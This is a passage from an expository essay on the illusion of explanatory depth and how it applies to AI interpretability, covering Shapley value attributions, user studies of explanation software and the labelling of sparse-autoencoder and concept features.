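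By the same reasoning, ratings that start at 1 or 2 should rise. These rises cancel out the falls and leave the average unchanged, unless the experimenter selected people or devices for their high first ratings. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain why a whole group's average falls. It is a more serious objection to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most, because researchers studying that effect sort people by their test scores. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* accepts that regression explains some of the effect and says that how much it explains is still debated.

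Wilson also tested the same people again a week later. They still showed part of the illusion, both for devices they had already explained and for new ones. When they explained devices again, their ratings fell further than in the first session. If the falls only corrected chance errors, there would be no reason for the second one to be larger.

A better objection is that people tend to give lower ratings the second time they answer any question about themselves. They may have thought about it for longer, or may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues had some people copy out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of devices also fell, by about half as much as those of people who had explained something. The fall without an explanation was very small (Cohen's d = 0.10), but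 studies without such a group will overstate the illusion.

The evidence is weaker for the device people had explained than for the other five. The difference from the copying group had a p-value of 0.046 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, it would have been about 0.09. Each person explained only one device, so this average is less precise than the average for the other five. In the third experiment, 145 people finished the copying task but only 119 finished an explanation, and those who gave up on explaining may have differed from those who stayed. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in that experiment, even though more people dropped out.

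People might also read the scale differently after writing an explanation. To prevent this, Meyers and colleagues told participants in the second experiment to consider from the start whether they could explain the causal chain, and ratings still fell. Such instructions can clarify what kind of understanding to rate, but they leave open how much of it deserves a 7. A person may take "very thorough" to mean three steps before writing and ten steps afterwards. This shift is consistent with the idea of an indeterminate end state, since we should expect it if the question didn't specify how many steps there were.

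### Borrowed understanding

People may also feel that they understand something because someone else does. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up natural phenomena, such as rocks that glow. Some people read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, and others read that scientists had not. Neither group received any explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher. This didn't happen when people read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb concluded that people don't clearly separate what they know from what others know and could tell them.

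Wilson gives the example of oxygen. Almost everyone knows that people need it to live, and only a few could explain why, but both groups would say they know it. People who believe that a full explanation exists and is easy to get may feel that their own search is finished. This could contribute to the illusion of understanding zips, since somebody certainly understands them. It can't easily explain why people who fail to explain a zip then lower their ratings of how well they understand unrelated things such as snow, because the failure taught them nothing about whether scientists understand snow.

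Borrowing other people's knowledge is often right, and Keil argues that science depends on it. Most researchers who use brain scanners know little about how the signals become a picture, and a molecular biologist may rely on specialists in crystallography, statistics and chemistry for one project. These researchers need a good sense of whom to trust and when to ask, but they would be mistaken to count the specialists' knowledge as their own.

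### Scientists have no answer to check against

Ylikoski sees several difficulties for scientists. They have no expert's explanation to compare with their own, they disagree about what makes an explanation good, and they often have to judge the understanding of a whole field. They can't tell from their own sense of understanding what their colleagues know, so they go by reputation, and colleagues who want funding have reasons to sound more certain than they are.

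Scientific habits do little to correct this. Journals have detailed rules for reporting methods and data but none for presenting explanations, which tend to be vague and appear in the discussion section. Ylikoski describes some researchers as fishing for explanations, because they collect facts about the causes of something and believe these must explain it, without saying which question the facts would answer. Others master a difficult theory and mistake their ease with it for an understanding of its subject. An economist can learn to solve a model of inflation without being able to say what would happen to prices if a government tried a new policy.

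Ylikoski offers these as hypotheses and says he found little research that tests them. Scientists have other ways to check their explanations, such as making predictions, carrying out interventions and facing critics who want to prove them wrong. These checks are good at exposing false explanations but less good at exposing true ones that stop early, because an incomplete explanation can keep making correct predictions for a long time.

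He suggests that scientists make explanations more explicit by stating the contrast they want to explain, or by trying to rewrite the explanation as an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises. Most explanations aren't arguments of this kind, but trying to rewrite them this way reveals hidden assumptions. It won't expose a vague term that stands in for a missing mechanism, or circular reasoning, since a circular argument is logically valid.

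### An experiment that would isolate the end state

To test the effect of an indeterminate end state separately, an experimenter would have to tell people what a complete explanation includes without teaching them any of it. Before first rating their understanding of a zip, everyone could read the same five questions about it, such as what holds the teeth together when someone pulls them sideways. The experimenter would tell half of them that a complete explanation answers these five questions and nothing else, and the other half that these are a few of the many questions one could ask. Both groups would get the same reminder of the mechanism, which on its own lowered ratings in Zemla and Corral's experiments. If the indeterminate end state matters, the first group's initial ratings should better predict how many of the questions they can answer, and should fall less after they try.

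Nobody seems to have run this experiment, though several have come close. Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants that they would have to prove their knowledge. They report that this reduced the fall but did not remove it, in a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015). A warning gives people a reason to check their knowledge more carefully, but it doesn't give them anything to check it against.

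Johnson, Murphy and Messer found in 2016 that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood a device after reflecting on whether they could explain it, though by less than after writing an explanation. According to Wilson and Marsh, reflection had a larger effect for complex devices such as a vacuum cleaner than for simple ones such as Velcro. People may be able to tell that a vacuum cleaner would take a lot of explaining without knowing the explanation. Johnson and colleagues' result could also come partly from asking the same question twice, as Meyers and colleagues warn.

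Even after the standard training, people have to guess what a complete explanation of a zip would include, because the one complete explanation they are shown as an example of a 7 is of how a crossbow works.

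## Feature attributions: what the scores say and what readers take from them

Readers can learn something true about one output from a feature attribution, but much less about how the model works than they may think. It is hard to say where an explanation of a zip ends, but a feature attribution seems complete because each input to the model gets one score. In the most widely used kind, Shapley values, the scores also add up to a total that the reader can check.

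### How to compute a Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case, such as a loan applicant, and its output for a reference case, called the baseline.

To find the Shapley value of an applicant's income, we start with the baseline and replace its values with the applicant's, one at a time, noting how far the output moves when we replace the income. This may depend on which inputs we have already replaced, so we do it in every possible order and take the average. As a formula, which Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give in nearly this form:

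$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $i$ is the input we want to score, and $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value. $S$ is any set of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's, so the square brackets contain the effect of replacing $i$'s baseline value with the applicant's just after doing the same for the inputs in $S$. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ and the rest come after it. The sigma means we add up the results for every possible $S$, including the empty set.

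With 20 inputs, each input has more than half a million such sets, so programs like SHAP usually estimate the values.

### Three loan models with the same scores

Suppose two models score loan applicants on two inputs, a steady job and a clean credit record, each of which is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The baseline is someone with neither, (0,0), and our applicant has both, (1,1). Model A gives a score of 1 only to people who have both. Model B adds 0.5 for each.

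In model A, replacing the job first leaves the score at 0, while replacing it second raises the score from 0 to 1. The job's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.5. In model B, the job adds 0.5 in either order, so its value is also 0.5. The credit record has a value of 0.5 in both models too. A third model, C, which gives a score of 1 to anyone with at least one of the two, produces the same values.

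| Model | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Shapley values | Fall if the applicant loses one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| B: adds 0.5 for each | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: needs either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

An applicant who sees the two attribution scores can't tell whether losing their job would take away all of the model's score, half of it or none of it. The attributions therefore don't determine how the model works or what changing an input would do.

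Scores for more applicants would help distinguish the models. For someone with a job but a bad record, the job's value is 0 in model A, 0.5 in model B and 1 in model C. But no number of Shapley values can reveal a difference in procedure between two programs that always give the same outputs, because the formula uses only outputs. A cash register that carries the 1 and a language model that estimates the sum and finds the last digit separately would get identical attributions if they always gave the same answers.

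The scores also depend on the baseline. If we compare our applicant with someone who has a clean record but no job, the job gets a score of 1 for model A and the record gets 0. The baseline sets the contrast we are explaining. We can ask why she scored 1 rather than what someone with neither a job nor a clean record would score, or rather than what someone with only a clean record would score. These are different questions, and each has its own correct answer. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they replace an input they treat as missing. Some use a fixed value and others draw values from other people's data, and the versions can disagree about the same output.

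### Four questions a reader may have in mind

Shapley values show what moved one output away from the baseline. Readers may think the values also show how the model computes its outputs, how it behaves on other cases, or what causes the outcome in the world.

Suppose a lender sees that an applicant's postcode raised their predicted risk of default by ten percentage points. That figure describes only one prediction, so the lender can't tell from it whether the model treats the postcode separately or combines it with income. If the model combines them, the same postcode might lower the predicted risk of a richer applicant. Even if the model always treats the postcode the same way, moving house may not help anyone repay a loan, because the postcode may only stand in for something else, such as local wages.

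Someone who takes the ten points as an account of the model's procedure is confusing levels of analysis. Expecting the same effect for other applicants is a different mistake, because it generalises from one case but stays at the level of inputs and outputs. Thinking that postcodes cause default confuses the model with the world it makes predictions about.

### Scores that add up

Shapley values always add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline, leaving nothing for any further input to explain. This property is called completeness (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*).

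This suggests a hypothesis about the illusion of explanatory depth, which is that readers may take a list of scores for a complete explanation because the scores add up to 100 per cent. An explanation of how a brake works has no clear end, but such a list appears to have one. An itemised bill also adds up to its total, but it doesn't explain how the shop set the prices.

The hypothesis may well be untested, but the closest evidence shows that readers use the sum. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from bars that showed each input's contribution. Every student who saw which way each input pushed the prediction learned to add up the bars, at least roughly. The study doesn't show whether the sum makes readers feel that nothing is missing.

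Other results suggest that attributions don't always feel complete. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including Shapley values. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. But they were judging whether an applicant could use the explanations to contest the decision, a standard that most readers don't have. Only nine experts completed the questionnaire. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which fewer than 35 per cent of participants agreed that the heatmaps seemed complete, even when the heatmaps were fully accurate. The heatmaps had no numbers to add up, though, so this result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

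One could test the hypothesis directly by showing two groups the same scores and telling only one group that the scores account for the whole difference. If the hypothesis is right, that group should rate the explanation as more complete and feel better able to predict what would happen if an input changed, but its predictions should be no more accurate.

### Lenders who explored a model's predictions

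*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to Shapley values. Participants acted as private lenders on an imaginary website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower.

The interface looked like a spreadsheet with 16 loan requests, one in each row. Each prediction started from 32 per cent, the share of loans in the data that had defaulted. A cell was red if its value raised the prediction and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could point at a cell to see the size of the effect. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load other requests or invent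 a borrower and see what the model predicted.

The researchers ran the study with 40 people from a university mailing list, who each took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers, who took part alone. Everyone rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers told them that a 1 meant being able to name the inputs and what the model predicts, a 4 meant knowing which inputs matter more than others, and a 7 meant knowing how much particular values matter and how they interact.

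| Average rating after | Moderated (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many they had got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63 per cent of the moderated participants and 72 per cent of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the Shapley values. The moderated participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So they had learned something about the model, but less than they thought. Writing an explanation reliably lowered ratings only in the moderated group, who had also explored the interface for longer (9.8 minutes,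 compared with 3.8 for the crowd workers).

Chromik and colleagues had expected an illusion partly because of level confusion, which they call label/mechanism confusion. Participants could name the inputs and see what each had done for some borrowers, but the Shapley values did not show how the inputs interact. The six moderated participants who thought aloud noticed that inputs interacted but often misjudged how much the interactions mattered. One remembered self-employed people in rural areas as high risk, a simple rule that left out other inputs that had an effect, such as gender.

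This account is plausible, but the study couldn't test whether hidden interactions caused the illusion, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation of the same model. The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any Shapley values, well above their final 3.64, so they were probably overconfident to begin with. The rise to 4.75 could come from the explanations or from spending more time with the predictions. Their ratings fell only when they saw their results, so the drop may partly be a reaction to a low mark.

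The questions also asked about new borrowers, so they tested whether people could generalise, not whether they knew the model's mechanism. To test whether people confuse the label with the mechanism, one could give half of the participants a model without interactions, like model B, where the scores leave out much less. If this confusion causes the illusion, the illusion should be smaller in that half.

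### Acting on the scores

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit. One group of 100 got no explanation and another got Shapley values. All participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two factual questions on each of three topics.

| What the factual questions asked | Rating: no explanation | Rating: Shapley values | Correct out of 2: no explanation | Correct out of 2: Shapley values |
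|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a fact counted for or against the applicant | 4.06 | 4.45 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| How to change the application to improve its chances | 3.97 | 4.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| What would happen if other facts were different | 3.93 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

People who saw Shapley values felt more able to change their application, but were hardly better at choosing a change that would help. Shapley values did help them say which facts had counted for or against them, which is what the scores describe.

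One correct answer was to ask for 3,500 euros instead of 1,500. Few people would guess that, which may explain why scores on that topic were so low. Still, a third group did much better, averaging 1.36 correct answers out of 2. They saw a simpler model that adds up points, and how many points it gave each fact. A fourth group read how much the amount or duration of the loan would have to change for the algorithm to accept it, and averaged 1.05. This explanation nearly gave them the answers, so the comparison favours them. But their result also shows that an explanation can help people act if it is about what they might change.

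### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Professional training doesn't prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation software on a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP. The other six used generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, so the scores describe how the model actually computes its predictions.

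The researchers had prepared six problems for the participants to find. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as might happen if someone filled in missing ages with the average. The model then predicted high incomes for people aged 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One said of the effect, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

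The participant who accepted the effect of being 38 was using an additive model, so hidden interactions can't have caused the mistake. The chart correctly showed what the model did, but the participant assumed that the world worked the same way. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, one respondent praised the model for "correctly" predicting higher incomes for widowed people, who might have inherited money. The model had found a pattern in census data, and the respondent supplied the explanation.

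Kaur and colleagues also showed some survey participants charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than participants who saw the unaltered charts did. People who used the additive models read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

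### What the scores cannot show

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem shown with Model A is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that when a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients, another popular method, meet both conditions.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone. It gives 0.2 to an income of zero, our baseline, and 0.7 to an applicant's income of £40,000. Completeness requires income to get an attribution of 0.5, the whole difference. The attribution would be 0.5 whether the model's score rises, stays level or falls just above £40,000. So the applicant might see a large positive attribution for income, get a pay rise and have a worse chance of a loan.

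The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, provided they are flexible enough, as most neural networks are. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case in question, there is a model that has that attribution and behaves that way. So a user who has only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether a higher income would help or harm. The main exceptions are linear models, such as model B.

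Attributions may work better on the models people actually train than a theorem about every possible model suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

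They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. The loan applicant could enter a higher income and see what happens. This can take many runs when there are many inputs. Checking whether small changes to ten pixels affect an image model could take about 20,000 runs, even with some assumptions about how quickly its output can change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that group scores can succeed. In model A, the applicant would at least learn from a single score of 1 for the job and record that the two affect the result jointly.

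### The case for a narrower question

None of this makes the scores wrong. A defender of Shapley values could say that they show what moved this output, and that readers are mistaken to expect more. John-Mathews's results support this, since people who saw Shapley values did better than every other group at saying what had counted for or against them. A bank employee who has to tell a customer which facts weighed most in a decision may need nothing else.

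Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that attributions can also help people predict a model's outputs. In their main experiment, with 335 people, those who saw attributions generally predicted better than those who saw no explanation. Much of this improvement is unsurprising, because people can work out the output by adding up complete attributions, without knowing anything else about the model. People who had practised with attributions generally still did better after the researchers took the scores away, which is a better sign of learning. However, the models had only five inputs.

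Predicting a model's outputs is also different from knowing how it produces them. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people graphs of a wandering line and asked them to predict which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line held a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked the stretch. The 51 people with fully accurate heatmaps averaged 69 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50. Of them, 23 got at least 80 per cent right, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Another nine named a wrong rule and two named none. Some may have known the rule without being able to put it into words.

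For other participants, the researchers shifted the heatmaps so that they covered only part of the correct stretch. When the heatmaps covered 55 per cent of it, people did barely better than guessing, yet 37 per cent still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those who saw accurate heatmaps. People's sense of understanding was lower when the explanation was worse, but not by nearly enough.

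### Whether attributions improve decisions

An explanation could still be useful if it led to better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. They reviewed cases with a model's predictions and one of the eight versions of Shapley values, or with no explanation. None of the versions made the participants more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident.

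This is the clearest recent evidence on decisions, because it includes people who do this work for a living and compares predictions shown with attributions to the same predictions shown without them. It doesn't show that the analysts misunderstood the scores, since they may have understood them and found that knowing what moved a prediction didn't help them tell whether it was right.

Turning explanations into prose may not help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between people who got explanations written by a language model and people who saw only the prediction. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation.

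The difficulty of the decision also matters. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 200 people in which explanations based on a model's inputs made people less likely to over-rely on the model when the decision was easy. The benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones the explanations may have made people rely on the model more.

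## Concept labels for what happens inside a model

Feature attributions score a model's inputs, so they leave out everything between the input and the output. Concept labels describe part of what happens in between. For example, someone might read that a network recognises zebras with the help of a "striped" pattern in its activity. How much they learn from this about the network depends on how the pattern got its label. In one common method, a person starts with the word and looks for a matching pattern. In another, a program finds the patterns and a person names them afterwards.

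### From a word to a pattern

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for networks that classify images. The activity of one layer in such a network is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

To test whether stripes matter when a model recognizes zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activity each picture produces in one layer of the model. They then fit a flat boundary that separates the two sets of recordings as well as possible. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

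The next step is to take photographs of zebras and calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $f(x)$ is the layer's activity, $h$ turns that activity into the zebra score, and $v$ is the concept activation vector, scaled to a length of 1. The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how steeply the zebra score rises with the activity of each unit. The dot means multiplying each slope by the matching number in $v$ and adding up the results. If $S(x)$ is positive, slightly more activity in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score for this photograph. The concept's final score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in any of them.

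A person supplies the word at the start, when they choose the pictures and call them "striped". Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras in one layer. But the test can't detect when a real pattern has the wrong name. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits.

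They also tested the method on networks where they could check how much each one relied on captions. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures. The captions were wrong more often in some training sets than in others. They then removed the captions, which should reduce accuracy only in a network that had relied on them. The concept scores closely matched the results. For example, all four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and the picture concept scored highly for cabs in all four.

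The researchers showed 50 people heatmaps for two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People correctly identified which mattered more 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### From a pattern to a word

A researcher who starts with a word can find only what they thought to look for. Looking at single units instead has its own problem, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call polysemanticity: one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical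 Units of Analysis*, write it as two steps:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

In these formulas $x$ is the layer's activity, $f$ lists the strength of every feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activity. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ turn activity into strengths, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. To rebuild the activity, we multiply each direction by the strength of its feature, add up the results and add the offsets $b_{\text{dec}}$. In a common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

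$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active. The researcher also chooses the number of features, called the dictionary size, in advance. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 in which each layer's activity consists of 768 numbers.

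These formulas contain no words. A person or a language model supplies them after training, by looking at the inputs on which a feature was most active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model reads up to ten of the excerpts that activated the feature most, along with others from across its range of activation, and summarizes what they share in one sentence. A second language model then uses that sentence to predict which of some new excerpts the feature is active on. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which might be labeled "mathematics", and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which might be labeled "typos".

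The usual label only summarizes which inputs activate a feature, and neither language model needs information about the feature's later effects. Some methods also consider how the feature affects the model's output.

### What "a feature for French" can mean

A researcher who reports that a language model has a feature for French could mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| What the claim means | How to test it | What it leaves open |
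|---|---|---|
| The feature shows whether a text is French | Predict the language of new texts from the feature | Whether the model uses the feature |
| The model uses the feature | Change the feature and see whether the output changes | What the feature does in the computation |
| We know what the feature does | Predict which later steps will change, and how, then check | How the weights bring this about |

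The same distinctions apply to a car. A mechanic can estimate from worn brake pads how far a car has travelled, but the brakes don't use this distance. The brakes fail if someone drains the brake fluid, so they must use the fluid. But a person could find this out without knowing that the fluid carries pressure from the pedal to the wheels.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions for neural networks and cites evidence that language models contain linguistic information they don't need for their task. The test in the second row can also miss a feature that matters. When researchers remove one part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the removed part had no use.

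In 2006 Craver warned that words such as "encode", "represent" and "process" are often filler terms in explanations of the brain, standing in for a mechanism that nobody has described yet. They are harmless as reminders of what is missing, but they give an illusion of understanding to anyone who forgets that they are provisional.

"A feature for French" can also be a filler term. Someone might explain a model's answer in French by saying that its French feature became active. That may be true and worth knowing, but it leaves out how the feature led to French words. By contrast, the researchers who studied how a language model adds 36 and 59 checked what one of their labelled features did by replacing it with another.

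The word "feature" adds to the confusion because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it sometimes refers to a pattern inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. A researcher who finds that a text is in French has found a property of the input, but not a pattern inside the model.

More precise labels don't solve this problem. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a quality check that instructs a language model to be wary of vague labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words". This check helps specify which inputs activate a feature, but even a perfectly precise description of those inputs can leave out the mechanism.

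A label can also suggest steps that the model may not take. Explaining a network's answer "bathroom" with the labels "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" suggests that it recognises these objects first. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that such objects were harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. They measured this with a different network from the one they wanted to explain, so the evidence is indirect, but the network being explained may well recognise the whole room more easily than the objects in it.

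### The same neuron on different texts

The best-known warning about concept labels is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied a language model from 2018. For each of a sample of BERT's neurons, the paper looked for the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences in questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about historical events, or perhaps were sentences that began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out or handing over objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections could have given the neuron a convincing but misleading label.

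The researchers found that other neurons also showed more than one pattern, with an average of 2.5 per neuron across four collections of text. Two people, working independently, both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. They also both saw one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activity, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful.

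This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in novels come from a different region than the furthest in Wikipedia. People therefore see a clear theme in each collection, even if the direction has no single meaning.

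A more varied collection makes this mistake less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels may avoid the illusion because the examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text. It also studied neurons that promote a particular next word, which are more likely to behave the same way in every context.

Image networks have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of a network twice, once with each of two picture collections, and 60 of them received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Concept activation vectors also depended on the collection. Across 32 words, the two vectors for the same word had an average similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Most of the vectors still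 identified their concept quite well within their own collection.

### How well current labels predict activity

Some recent labels do well when people test them. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a system that finds medical texts, and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their combined judgement was right for 27 of 30 passages, where guessing would get about 15 right. But the features came from the 60 whose labels had scored best in automatic tests, so the result doesn't show how good labels usually are.

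In a broader study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, three experts used the team's software to judge the labels of 16,384 features in one layer of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They found that between 45 and 51 per cent of the features had good labels. For most of the others, they attributed the problem to the feature rather than the label, because the feature was active on inputs with no common pattern.

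Each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only about 90 to 100 features, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. The program's default setting also put the features with the lowest automatic scores in the group that needed another look. The researchers had chosen that setting to split the features roughly in half, so the final share may partly reflect their choice.

Automatic scores for labels are hard to interpret. In one common test, a language model reads excerpts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a simple rule could beat the language models at this test without seeing any labels. The program that builds the test marks a fixed number of words in every excerpt where the feature is inactive, usually more than in excerpts where it is active. Given this number, the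 rule counted the marked words and was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the language models.

Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut. Even so, a high score alone is poor evidence for a label, because a method that had never read the label could get one. Chen also tested labels on ordinary text, cut at random places to remove such clues. A model's predictions of a feature's activity had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activity when it was given the right label, and 0.01 when it was given another feature's label. So the labels carry information, but the predictions account for only about a ninth of the variation in activity. A better model might make more accurate predictions from the same labels.

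More troublingly, labels can score well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. For the larger models, the labels scored about as well as labels for trained models.

Even a random network reacts in much the same way each time it receives the same word, so a label like "active on the word 'river'" can be accurate for one of its features. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features deep inside trained models responded to a wider range. A reader who sees an accurate label may conclude that the model has learned a concept, but the label only shows what activates the feature.

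In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed some parts of the autoencoder at random starting values, or let them move only a little. The labels for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The mildest restriction still left some room to learn, since it let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees.

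They also made artificial activity from 3,200 known features to check whether the autoencoders found them. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in activity. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activity fairly well from the wrong features.

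### How finely to divide the features

Someone listing the features of a language model has to decide when to stop, just as someone explaining a zip does. An autoencoder with a small dictionary may have a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. With a larger dictionary, that feature can split into separate ones for letters, digits and encoded text. The question "Which features does this layer have?" doesn't settle which list is right. Readers may not notice that someone had to choose the level of detail, because they see the finished list of labels but not the dictionary size.

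Leask and colleagues tested whether any one dictionary size could be correct. They looked for canonical units, a set of features that would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To test for completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some of these features made the reconstruction of the model's activity more accurate, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features included a feature for the phrase "make sure", which had no close match in a dictionary of 768.

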